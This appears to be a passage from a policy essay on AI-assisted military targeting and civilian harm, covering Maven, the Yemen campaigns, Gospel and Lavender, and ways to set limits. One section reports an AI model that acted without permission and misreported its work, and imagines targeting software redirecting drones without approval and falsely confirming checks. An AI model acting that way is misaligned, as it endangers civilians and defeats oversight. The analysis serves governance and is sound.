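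Looser rules could explain much, and perhaps all, of the rise in strikes. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which exempted strikes there from the 2013 "near certainty" standard. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* notes that reported air strikes increased dramatically after the designation. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

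The stricter rules thus covered about 15 of the 24 months before Maven and none of the months after. Strikes were also rising well before Maven arrived. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year in office, more than triple the previous year's count, and Maven reached Somalia only near the end of that year. Separating the effect of the new rules from that of Maven would require comparing the nine months between them with the period after Maven arrived, but those nine months probably contain too few harmful strikes for a conclusive comparison.

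The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used the software, and Shabibi considers it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. For example, on 1 April 2018, during the second period, a drone strike on a pickup killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes how a task force watched everyone who got into the truck and mistook the woman and child for an adult male. Maven had been in the country for about four months, but it is unclear whether anyone on the task force was using it.

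A case from Syria shows more directly how software can add a strike. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two passengers and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who later said that he and his two friends were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people wrongly judged it to be a threat. Without the detection, they might never have had to make that judgment.

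The US campaign in Somalia has since grown. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) takes its figure of 104 from US Africa Command's count up to the end of November. The command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025, so its figures now give the number of strikes but not the harm per strike.

### Two campaigns against the Houthis

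The United States recently fought two air campaigns in Yemen against the same opponent. The first, alongside Britain, ran from January 2024 to January 2025, and the second from 15 March to 6 May 2025.

Middle East Eye's *'Unprecedented' civilian death toll in Yemen from US air strikes in 2025* (2025) reports that Airwars counted at least 224 civilian deaths in the 2025 campaign. That is 71 more than the Pentagon's figure for that year. CBS News gave Airwars' count for the campaign as 258, apparently by mistake, which would make the gap 105. Middle East Eye reports that 258 is Airwars' minimum for all US actions in Yemen from 2002 until the campaign began.

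The 258 includes two decades of earlier operations as well as the 2024 campaign, so it can't be used as the second figure in the comparison. Two Yemen-focused counts cover both campaigns: the Yemen Data Project, which records air raids, and Mwatana for Human Rights' *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen*.

| Civilians killed | 2024 campaign | 2025 campaign |
|---|---|---|
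| Yemen Data Project | 21 | At least 238 |
| Mwatana for Human Rights | 5, including late 2023 | 208 |
| Airwars | Not separated | At least 224 |
| Pentagon | None acknowledged | 153 |

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports the breakdown of Mwatana's figures and the Pentagon's position on 2024. The counts for 2025 are fairly close, and the two that also cover the earlier campaign both show a very large increase.

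Deaths per strike are much harder to measure, because the sources count strikes differently. The Yemen Data Project recorded 339 strikes in 2025, or 0.7 deaths per strike. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) mentions more than 1,000, or about 0.2 deaths per strike. Euronews' *حصيلة صادمة* (2025) reports Airwars' count of 224 deaths but only 33 strikes, or nearly seven deaths per strike. The 33 are probably the strikes with reported civilian harm, since Airwars documented deaths in at least 30 incidents. A government that sets a limit on deaths per strike has to define a strike first, or a supplier could improve the rate thirtyfold by changing the definition.

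The Inquirer also quotes Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, as saying there were two to three times as many strikes in 2025 as under President Biden. The Yemen Data Project's count of deaths rose about elevenfold, so the average strike killed roughly four to six times as many people.

The choice of targets explains much of the death toll. Airwars attributes 152 of the 224 civilian deaths it recorded to two attacks, one on the fuel port of Ras Isa and one on a detention centre in Saada that held mostly African migrants. US forces said they were attacking oil facilities at the port, and most of the people killed there were staff. A better detector would not have saved the port workers, because US forces had decided to bomb the port. The other attacks still killed at least 72 civilians in under two months, more than three times the Yemen Data Project's figure for the whole previous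 campaign.

The 2025 strikes also reached areas that the earlier ones had not hit, such as Marib, according to ACLED, which collects data on conflicts. Wes Bryant, who used to run civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon, told Airwars that the usual level of civilian protection was nearly impossible at such a pace in dense cities, with no partner forces on the ground and little intelligence from local sources.

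None of the counts separates strikes that used AI from those that didn't. A Central Command official told Bloomberg in February 2024 that AI had helped to find rocket launchers in Yemen. The software was therefore already in use during the less deadly campaign, and its introduction can't explain the increase. AI may have helped the force keep up the pace of strikes in 2025, but the choice of targets and the move into populated areas could have produced the same toll without it.

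The 2025 campaign ended after 53 days with a deal in which the Houthis agreed to stop attacking ships. But according to ACLED, those attacks had declined in late 2024 and stopped with the Gaza ceasefire in January 2025, before the heavy bombing began, so the deal does not prove that intense bombing shortens a conflict. The Houthis also kept attacking Israel after the deal. At the earlier campaign's rate, US strikes would have taken more than 11 years to kill as many civilians as died in those 53 days.

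### Gospel, Lavender and the ceilings in Gaza

In Gaza, Israel combined rapid target production with high limits on civilian casualties. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had once produced about 50 targets in Gaza a year, but that in the 2021 war software produced 100 a day, and the military attacked half of them. *+972* magazine reported his remarks in November 2023 and identified the software as Gospel, which mainly proposes buildings as targets. In April 2024 the magazine reported, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that Lavender, which proposes people, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023.

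Israel said it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of that war, or about 430 a day, The Guardian reported in December 2023. In 2014 it struck between 5,000 and 6,000 targets in 51 days, roughly a quarter of that pace.

The officers also told *+972* that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant in the first weeks, and sometimes more than 100 to kill a senior commander. They said staff knew that Lavender was wrong about one person in ten. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians per strike, far more than in Israel's earlier wars in Gaza.

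The Israeli military denies that it uses AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It says analysts must check each target independently, and that it does not strike when it expects excessive civilian harm. It acknowledged to the Times that its rules changed after the Hamas attack, but said they remained lawful.

If the reports are right, the ceilings mattered more because there were so many targets. A per-strike ceiling does not limit the number of strikes, so going from 50 strikes a year to 50 similar strikes a day would multiply expected deaths by 365, even if every strike stayed within the ceiling.

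The software's effect can't be isolated here either. Gospel was already in use in 2021, under lower reported ceilings on civilian deaths, so its introduction alone doesn't explain the higher toll since 2023. Israel's war aims changed along with the ceilings, and Hamas fought from tunnels under a crowded city. Even the civilian harm per strike is uncertain, because Gaza's health ministry does not separate civilians from fighters in its death count.

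### What would show that AI lowered harm

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. That may be true of some strikes, because when a warning makes a crew hold fire, there are no casualties to count. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, but the Pentagon discloses so little that a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

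The fall in civilian harm in Afghanistan after 2009 is better documented, and it followed changes to orders and checkpoints. Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism used Airwars' data to review 884 US and coalition air operations in four countries. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that this investigation also linked the toll to policy, namely the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm commanders may accept. Night strikes caused the largest share of casualties. Bryant explained that a suspect is easier to find at home at night, when the family is there too. Software that detects when someone has come home could therefore help a force identify suspects more reliably while making its strikes deadlier.

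To show that a protective function works, an army would have to record every strike that a warning stopped and later find out who had been there. It would also need a comparison group. New software usually reaches units in stages, so the army could randomly choose which units get it first and compare them with the others under the same rules and in similar terrain. The comparison should include how many strikes each unit carries out. If the units with the software cause half as many deaths per strike but strike four times as often, they cause twice as many deaths in total, and the army could discover this before giving the software to every unit.

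### A limit on the whole campaign

Israel briefly had a limit on total harm. According to the New York Times, an order of 8 October 2023 allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day. If each strike endangered 20 civilians, that would have allowed 25 strikes a day. The military lifted the limit two days later. The limit permitted enormous harm and was hardly a protection goal, but it did tie the number of strikes to the harm they were expected to cause.

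A government can use the same link to set a protection goal at a level it is willing to defend. With a limit of 40 civilian deaths a year, a force whose strikes kill 0.4 civilians on average can carry out up to 100 strikes. If new software halves that average, the force can carry out up to 200. It has to prove the improvement before it can carry out the extra strikes, which gives commanders a reason to want accurate detectors and honest investigations. The government could also give civilians part of the benefit by lowering the limit to 30 deaths, which would still allow 150 strikes.

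The force would need a running total of civilian harm. Investigations take months, so staff could immediately add each strike's forecast harm, corrected for past forecasting errors, and replace it with the investigators' result when it arrives. Each strike would still need its own limit and legal judgement.

The total has to include every strike in the campaign, including covert strikes and those carried out with partners, whether a person or software proposed the target. DeCamp cites a Guardian investigation into a covert US drone campaign with the United Arab Emirates in the Puntland region of Somalia. If covert strikes didn't count, a force close to its limit could move some of its attacks into a covert programme.

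Military planners would object that an enemy who knew the limit could try to exhaust it by placing civilians near its own forces. A government could reduce that risk by disclosing the limit only to a legislative committee and the independent investigators, although outsiders would then find it harder to tell whether the force had kept to it. The government could also reserve part of the allowance for strikes that protect troops or civilians under immediate attack.

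A government may have good reasons to raise the limit as a war changes, but the commanders whose strikes count towards it should not be able to raise it themselves. If they think more strikes would shorten the war, they can ask the government for a higher limit and state in writing how many months they expect to save. The government can then check that prediction before it grants the next increase.

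## Why unknown future capabilities complicate the design

A limit on civilian deaths in a campaign may stay in force for years, while the software that proposes targets can change every few weeks. The government that sets the limit doesn't know how capable AI systems will become, how reliably they will follow their instructions, what else people will use the same capabilities for, or how opponents will adapt. It could guess right about one and still be badly wrong about the others. For example, a future system might recognise civilians far better than today's systems do, but also be more likely to ignore an order to wait.

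### What CNA ruled out in 2022

Lewis and Ilachinski had to judge what AI could do when they looked for ways it might protect civilians. They described three practices that reduce harm. One is patience. When a car kept approaching a checkpoint after a soldier fired a warning flare, he noticed the haze and decided he had time to fire a second one, and the driver stopped. Another is finding a less dangerous way to do the same job. One unit in Afghanistan replaced its raids with a census, which helped it understand the area and find fighters hiding among the residents. Another unit positioned snipers beforehand so that it would rely less on air strikes when it came under fire. Planners can also shape an operation in advance, for instance by letting fighters leave a town and pursuing them later somewhere else.

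Lewis and Ilachinski thought software might be able to handle patience, because pausing an attack when certain risks are present is a fairly well-defined task. They considered the other two practices too complex and open-ended for AI, which they described as powerful but narrow.

That was a fair view in February 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT nine months later, and an officer can now describe a planned raid to a language model and ask for ten safer ways to achieve the same result. A census might well be on the list. But the model may also suggest posting snipers where no roof has a clear view, or taking a census in a village where insurgents kill anyone who talks to soldiers. An army could test how useful such lists are by having experienced planners rate proposals without telling them whether an officer or a model wrote each one.

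A buyer who took the 2022 view as permanent would have left no place in the system for planning software, while one who bet on rapid progress might have cut the planning staff and had nobody left to tell good proposals from bad ones.

### Four scenarios for 2030

Forecasts of AI capabilities over the next few years still vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and treats all four as plausible. The last column below is an illustration that is not part of the OECD's analysis.

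| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Possible use in protecting civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but make errors and need a lot of human help | Simple alerts, with a person checking each one |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants that can correct some of their own errors | Drafting less harmful plans for staff to assess |
| Progress continues | Complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Checking a whole target list against maps, images and past reports |
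| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, but mostly still lag at physical ones | Planning a whole campaign around a protection goal |

One common measure of progress is the length of software task that AI systems can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. The report put this at 30 minutes, doubling roughly every seven months. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Over four years, 30 minutes would grow to about 58 hours at the slower rate and about 2,000 hours, or a working year, at the faster one.

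Neither figure predicts how well software will recognise civilians. The tasks are software projects that leave out complications such as incomplete information, which is much of what makes targeting hard. A targeting system that was right only 80 percent of the time would be a disaster. Some abilities also appear suddenly. Language models became much better at adding large numbers once users told them to work step by step, so anyone who had tested them without that instruction would have underestimated them.

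The safety report warns policymakers against both underestimating new abilities and overreacting to advances that may never work in practice. It recommends planning for several scenarios. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they published an update to the report's 2025 edition because a single annual report could not keep up. A targeting limit that a government reviews every ten years would fall much further behind.

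### A more able model that OpenAI withheld

A more capable system will not necessarily stay within its instructions. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the model in September after internal tests. It had become better at complex tasks but worse at keeping to the limits that users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also misreported what it had or hadn't done more often than its predecessor, according to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

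Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization". The Otago Daily Times article *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* quotes her statement in full. None of these reports gives a failure rate, and the model was a general assistant, so the case is weak evidence about how often targeting software would overstep. But it shows that a developer can improve one quality of a model and damage another in the same update.

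An army might use a similar model to draft plans and require an officer's approval before any drone moves. The model might redirect a drone without approval because waiting would delay the task. It might also report that it had compared a site with the no-strike list when the comparison had failed. The false report could be more dangerous, because it would give staff written confirmation of a failed check. Before the Minab strike, staff trusted a check that nobody had even specified. The army should keep its own log of database searches in a separate program that the model cannot edit, and build drones that accept orders only with an officer's key.

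An acceptance test that counts only completed tasks would not detect this problem. If an old model oversteps in 1 percent of tasks and a new one in 2 percent, the new one will still score higher if it completes far more tasks. If the army then gives the new model 5,000 tasks a month, up from the old model's 1,000, the number of oversteps will rise from 10 a month to 100.

Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it remains difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Commercial customers may accept some overstepping if the model finishes the job. An army should usually prefer a model that stops too often, because an unnecessary stop usually just causes a delay.

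### The same detector in other hands

A sensor that finds a family in a cellar allows a crew to hold fire, but it would also help a crew that wanted to kill the family. Lewis and Ilachinski list research on detecting people behind walls from Wi-Fi signals among the techniques that could reduce civilian harm. They do not discuss how a government that persecutes a minority might use it.

In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) argues that the risks will remain even if the systems improve. Software that can distinguish friend from foe could also target particular people or groups for killing, and capable autonomous weapons could spread to repressive regimes and terrorists. Hehir works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules, but her argument doesn't depend on the institute's politics. A program that ranks villages by civilian population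 to help forces avoid harming civilians would work just as well for choosing where to massacre them.

The cost of such software may fall quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that, if algorithms improve at the fastest rate consistent with current evidence, developers in 2030 could match today's abilities with a tenth to a hundredth of the computing power. An armed group might then be able to afford a detector that only a rich state can build today.

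Designers can limit how much a protective function reveals. A missile's detector only has to abort the attack when it finds civilians, so it doesn't need to send anyone a map of occupied houses. Somebody could still build a map by pointing the detector at one house after another, which is a reason to limit and record the number of searches. These measures reduce misuse of the army's own equipment, but they don't stop another government from building a detector to find civilians and attack them.

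### One ambulance among fifty

Opponents will also change their behaviour once they know what the software looks for. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, warns that if fighters misuse a single ambulance or school bus, a system might start to treat all such vehicles as legitimate targets. Suppose a town has 50 ambulances and fighters use one to move rockets. A program that learns to associate ambulances with rockets would put the other 49 in danger. A safer design would let the software apply the finding only to that vehicle and for a limited time, and would let only a person change how it treats ambulances in general.

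Viveros Álvarez also mentions inputs designed to make software classify civilian infrastructure as military. An opponent might do this to provoke an attack on a water plant, because the outrage would be worth more to it than the plant. Unlike a false red cross, which usually prevents an attack, this trick would cause an attack on civilians.

Rivals may react to a military AI system long before anyone knows whether it works. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) suggests that governments may overestimate AI weapons because they fear investing too little. Their rivals then invest as well. Each side has a reason to field its system first, which leaves less time to find out how it affects civilians.

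### Robots without fear

Even people who agree about all this may disagree about whether to allow autonomous weapons. One of the best-known arguments against a ban comes from Arkin, the designer of the ethical governor. It has four premises:

1. Soldiers kill civilians unlawfully out of fear, anger, exhaustion or a desire for revenge, and laws and training have not put an end to it.
2. A robot would have no such emotions and would not need to protect itself, so it could hold fire when it was unsure. It could also have better sensors.
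3. In some narrow missions, robots may therefore come to follow the laws of war better than soldiers do.
4. A ban would give up the civilian lives that such robots could save.

Arkin concludes in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that a ban would be premature. The US government has made a similar argument at the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

Arkin hopes robots could avoid scenario fulfilment, a kind of confirmation bias that affects people under stress. He cites the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. But software can make a similar mistake if its data or training leads it to the same wrong conclusion every time. Arkin could fairly reply that engineers can repair software once somebody finds the fault, whereas nobody can remove fear from a soldier, but this doesn't help with faults that nobody has found yet.

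Arkin also compares robots with unaided soldiers, which may be the wrong comparison. Suppose soldiers misidentify civilians in 5 percent of attacks, robots do so in 3 percent, and soldiers with a civilian detector do so in 2 percent. The robots would make fewer mistakes than unaided soldiers, but ten more per 1,000 attacks than soldiers with detectors. Arkin is open to such aids, and in a later article (Arkin, 2015) he suggests missiles that decide when *not* to fire and software that advises soldiers on ethics.

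The missions he has in mind also reduce the benefit. He would use armed robots only alongside soldiers, in tasks such as guarding a demilitarised zone, and in wars between states, where they are less likely to meet civilians. That lowers the risk to civilians but also leaves fewer for the robots to save. Clearing rooms, another of his examples, could make a bigger difference but would be much harder to do safely.

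Arkin supports a moratorium until researchers know whether the humanitarian benefits are achievable, and he would accept a ban if they are not. He adds that researchers who call this goal unattainable are in effect calling AI itself unattainable. Progress since 2015 has supported his optimism about what machines can do, but it hasn't shown that they will reliably do what people tell them.

### Promises and present use

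A second argument concerns the systems that armies have now:

1. An army may use a weapon only if there is evidence that people can use it lawfully in the intended conditions, which includes telling civilians from fighters.
2. A forecast about a future version is not evidence about the current one.
3. For many current AI systems, that evidence is missing.

The promise of safer military AI later can't justify using today's systems. Arkin reads existing law as forbidding the use of such weapons until they have demonstrated adequate distinction and proportionality. He argues against a permanent ban, so a government could consistently accept his argument and still refuse to use today's systems.

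The third premise is a factual claim that an army could disprove by publishing its tests. Simmons-Edler and colleagues find no binding standards for how states design, validate or deploy military AI. Viveros Álvarez distrusts the success rates that armies advertise because they can shift as a system learns. Basic records may also be missing. According to Hehir, when the Pentagon was asked about strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had played a part.

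Testing a new system before using it can save lives on balance, despite the common objection that more civilians will die during the delay if the system is better. Suppose current methods kill 100 civilians a year, and a new system will either halve that number or double it. Using the system immediately lowers expected deaths only if the chance that it is the better kind is above two-thirds. Now suppose that three months of silent trials would reveal which kind it is. If the system is good, about 12 more civilians die because of the delay. If it is bad, the trial prevents 100 extra deaths over a year. Testing first is the better choice unless the government is almost 90 percent sure that the system is good. A government that is this sure should be able to explain why, though real trials are less conclusive than this.

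Defenders of AI also point out that nobody demands such proof from soldiers. This is a reasonable complaint, and a misidentification limit should apply to every strike, whether a person or a machine proposed the target. But an army usually has years of experience with its older methods, so it has at least some idea of how they fail.

### However accurate the machine

Some philosophers think machines should not decide to kill even if they never make a mistake. A simple version of the argument runs as follows:

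1. Even in war, an attacker must respect the enemy as a human being, so a person has to decide that this human being may die.
2. A machine cannot show that respect, however accurate it is.
3. A machine should therefore not make the decision.

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted. He still argues that it is unethical, because the ban on attacking civilians is based on a duty of respect as well as on the number of lives it saves, and that duty also applies to enemy soldiers.

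The 2022 paper *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* offers a different standard. An action in a just war meets the basic requirement of respect if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes fighters from others, does not target civilians and minimises incidental harm to them. A machine would meet this standard by acting as a responsible combatant would, though the paper leaves open whether any machine can.

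The two sides disagree about whether respect lies in the conduct of an attack or in the attitude of whoever decides on it. Neither a cruise missile nor an autonomous weapon has an attitude to its victims, but a person chooses the missile's target. With an autonomous weapon, a commander chooses an area and a type of target, and the weapon finds the individual targets. If the commander's choice is specific enough, it may satisfy Sparrow's concern. That becomes less plausible as the area gets wider and the mission gets longer.

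Sparrow has also argued that nobody, whether programmer, commander or machine, could fairly be held responsible for a death that an autonomous weapon causes. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that responsibility is less important morally than whether the weapon distributes the risks of war fairly. This matters to civilians because a robot that protects soldiers by moving the danger onto villagers could reduce total deaths and still be unfair.

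The argument about respect doesn't depend on the error rate, so no test result can settle it. A government has to decide what it thinks of the argument before it orders an autonomous weapon, and better software later gives it no new reason to change its mind. But none of the three arguments applies to a machine that can only hold fire, so protective functions are among the few designs that people on every side could support.

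### Collingridge's dilemma

If a government waits until it knows what the technology can do, the technology may by then be hard to change. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

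In 2017, for example, the Pentagon could have required Project Maven to include a civilian detector at little extra cost, but few people would have guessed that the software would later process thousands of targets a day. The need for a detector is much clearer now, but adding one would be harder because staff already depend on Maven.

Collingridge's answer was to choose arrangements that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. An army can do this by making protective functions separable, so that engineers can add, replace or test one without rebuilding the rest of the system. Suppose a spare data connection and a mount for a colour camera cost $1,000 per drone at the design stage, and $10,000 once the drones are in service. Including them early is cheaper if the chance of needing them is above

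early cost ÷ late cost = 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10 percent

Any civilian harm while the drones wait for refitting lowers that figure. The army doesn't have to predict which detector will be best in five years, as long as it leaves room for a new one.

Keeping the detector separate from the target-selection software also limits how much of the system an update affects. Engineers can replace the detector without changing the target-selection software, so the results of that software's earlier trials still apply. They should still retest the two together, since one could delay or override the other.

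Some proposals would regulate only systems much more capable than today's. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe an influential definition that covers only weapons that can expand their own abilities beyond human expectations without human help. A government using that definition would leave most current systems without special oversight. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would instead examine any system that depends on machine learning, carries the associated risks, and helps select targets or advises on lethal force. Officials can apply that rule today without forecasting future capabilities.

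### When five percent is too much

A numerical limit can also become outdated. Suppose staff without AI mistake civilians for combatants in 5 percent of strikes, and a government makes that rate the maximum for any system. The limit would allow 50 mistaken attacks in 1,000 strikes. If the best systems a few years later make only ten, the limit would still allow five times as many.

If the limit on errors is 5 percent and the software's error rate is lower, an army could loosen the software's settings to get more targets. At a strict setting, the software proposes 1,000 targets, of which ten are civilian. At a looser setting, it proposes 2,000, of which 100 are civilian. The looser setting has an error rate of 5 percent, so the army would stay within the limit while making ten times as many mistaken attacks.

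Setting the limit at 1 percent from the start could be just as harmful. If the best available system had an error rate of 3 percent, the limit would rule it out. If the limit applied only to software, the army would keep using staff who are wrong 5 percent of the time, and would make 20 more mistakes per 1,000 strikes than it would with the banned system.

A better rule initially sets the limit at the error rate people already achieve. Each year, the limit falls to the lowest rate that independent tests have demonstrated in comparable conditions, with an allowance for luck. If a system makes ten mistakes in 1,000 independent trials, its measured rate is 1 percent, but testers can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 1.7 percent, which would become the new limit. If the system then makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 trials, the limit falls to about 1.2 percent.

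People can apply this rule without knowing which of the four scenarios for 2030 is right. The limit stays at 5 percent if progress stalls, and falls as soon as the evidence is available if progress accelerates.

Suppliers may have a reason to hide improvements, because a good result this year means a tougher requirement next year. The government can weaken that incentive by basing the limit on the best system from any supplier and by paying more for lower error rates. It also needs separate limits for very different conditions. If the best system has an error rate of 1 percent in summer and 3 percent in snow, a single limit of 1.2 percent would prohibit its use in snow. But the limit shouldn't rise automatically when performance gets worse, because an army could then get a looser limit by being careless.

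The limit on the whole campaign still has to apply, because extra strikes can cancel out a lower error rate.

### Permissions that expire

A government can also set an end date on each permission to use a system, so that the army has to show that the system still meets the limit before the permission is renewed. Under a permanent permission, critics have to prove that the system has become dangerous, usually with data that the army controls. The permission should also name the version, task and area of use, so that a tool for analysing video cannot become a targeting tool, as Maven did, unless somebody decides that it should.

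How long a permission should last depends on how fast the software is changing. At the two doubling times above, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow by a factor of 11 to 64 over two years, but only by a factor of about two or three over six months. Coding is a poor proxy for targeting, but the difference suggests that two years is too long for anything built on a general language model. A program that only compares coordinates with a list could have a longer permission.

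The system's permission might end in the middle of a battle, and commanders would naturally ask for more time. If they always get it, the end date doesn't limit the system's use. The government could decide beforehand what the system may still do after its permission ends. For example, the system might keep warning about civilians but stop proposing targets. A minister could allow a short extension in writing, giving a reason that the independent investigators can read.

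### Taking a system out of service

OpenAI could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra fairly easily because customers did not yet depend on it. An army at war may find it much harder to give up a system it uses every day. Suppose it had 50 analysts, each able to check ten targets a day, and cut its staff to ten analysts after the software arrived. If it switches the software off, it can check only 100 targets a day, down from 500. Unless commanders accept a shorter target list, staff will either skip checks or keep using a system they know is faulty.

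The army should therefore practise withdrawing the system in exercises, with the previous version ready to take over. A headquarters could work without the new system for several days and measure how many of the civilian targets planted in the exercise its staff still catch. The exercise should also test whether an order to stop reaches every copy of the software, including those on drones whose radio links the enemy is jamming. Control can fail quickly. Hehir describes a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for only three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize, and the Coast Guard had to rescue the tugboat's captain.

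Engineers should be able to withdraw one part of the system at a time. If the targeting software starts to classify market traders as fighters, the army has to switch it off at once, but it will still want the detector that warns crews about people near a target. If a single switch controls both, turning off the targeting software also turns off the warnings, so a commander may hesitate to do it.

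## Rules that can hold as capabilities change

An off switch protects civilians only if someone has a duty to use it. Governments have to write such duties before they know how well the software will work, and it may turn out much better or much worse than they expected. The table shows what six kinds of rule would do in each case if nobody amended them.

| Rule | If systems become much better | If they prove worse than expected |
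|---|---|---|
| Ban on a type of weapon or target | Still forbids them, even if they would spare civilians | Already keeps them out of use |
| Time-limited moratorium | Ends on its date | Also ends on its date |
| Performance standard | Admits them once tests show the improvement | Excludes them if tests reveal the fault |
| Senior approval of each weapon | Officials can approve them one by one | Old approvals stand until someone reopens them |
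| Required protective functions | Better detectors fit in if the design left room | Warnings and refusals catch some of the errors |
| Supplier's contract limit | The supplier decides whether to relax it | The supplier can refuse, but the army can buy elsewhere |

### Bans on weapons and on targets

States discuss limits on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members. A 1995 protocol to the treaty bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. The ban has not become obsolete even though lasers have improved a great deal, because it depends on what a weapon is designed to do rather than how well it works.

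The ICRC wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons that would work partly in this way. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict the rest. As testing improves, fewer weapons should count as unpredictable, so that part of the ban would shrink without an amendment. The ban on targeting people would stay the same however accurate the weapons became. People who think a human must decide on each death will see this as the ban's main strength, while Arkin would worry about the lives that robots might have saved.

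Neither prohibition would have kept the school in Minab off the target list, because people approved that strike. Maven, Gospel and Lavender all propose targets for people to approve, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover them unless states widened the definition.

In November 2026, the CCW's members held a review conference in Geneva. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* describes a proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to start formal negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the CCW decides by consensus. The members agreed instead that government experts would spend two years developing an instrument and would recommend whether to make it binding.

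The previous review conference, in 2021, only sent the subject back to the experts, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. By 2026 the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). But there is still no binding rule, and a single objection in 2028 could prevent one. Countries that want a ban could adopt one among themselves, as many did for landmines. That would not bind any of the three opponents, though it might put some pressure on them.

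### When the time runs out

In 2019, seven researchers who disagreed about a ban worked out what they could all support. They included Arkin, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns for a ban, and Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon group that drafted American policy on autonomous weapons. Their *Autonomous Weapon Systems: A Roadmapping Exercise* proposed a time-limited moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons that attack people, with possible exceptions. It also proposed principles on human involvement in the use of force, safeguards against accidental escalation, steps to keep such weapons from criminals and terrorists, and research into technology that reduces harm to non-combatants.

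A moratorium presumably suited both sides because it left the question of a permanent ban open. But a fixed-term moratorium can expire before anyone has learned what they needed to know. If states had adopted a five-year moratorium in 2020, they would have had to decide whether to renew it in 2025, when software was far more capable but there was hardly any public evidence on how often it misidentified civilians. States could instead keep a moratorium until independent tests show that the weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

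The Pentagon is putting time limits on approvals, rather than on bans, for weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memorandum in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to give interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk. If the evidence is still missing when the time limit expires and nobody acts, a temporary approval protects civilians better than a moratorium, because armies have to stop using the weapon instead of being allowed to start.

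However, the memorandum also pressures officials to approve requests. Anyone who rejects one must sign an explanation that goes to a task force, and ExecutiveGov mentions no such duty for those who approve one. The memorandum also says lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of getting the information they need. These rules are defensible for a weapon that attacks drones, since people can also die if a defence comes too late, but they would be a poor model for weapons that attack people.

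### Reliable at what?

A performance standard can adjust in both directions, and it can cover decision-support software as well as weapons. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, is the nearest thing the United States has to a general standard for military AI. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

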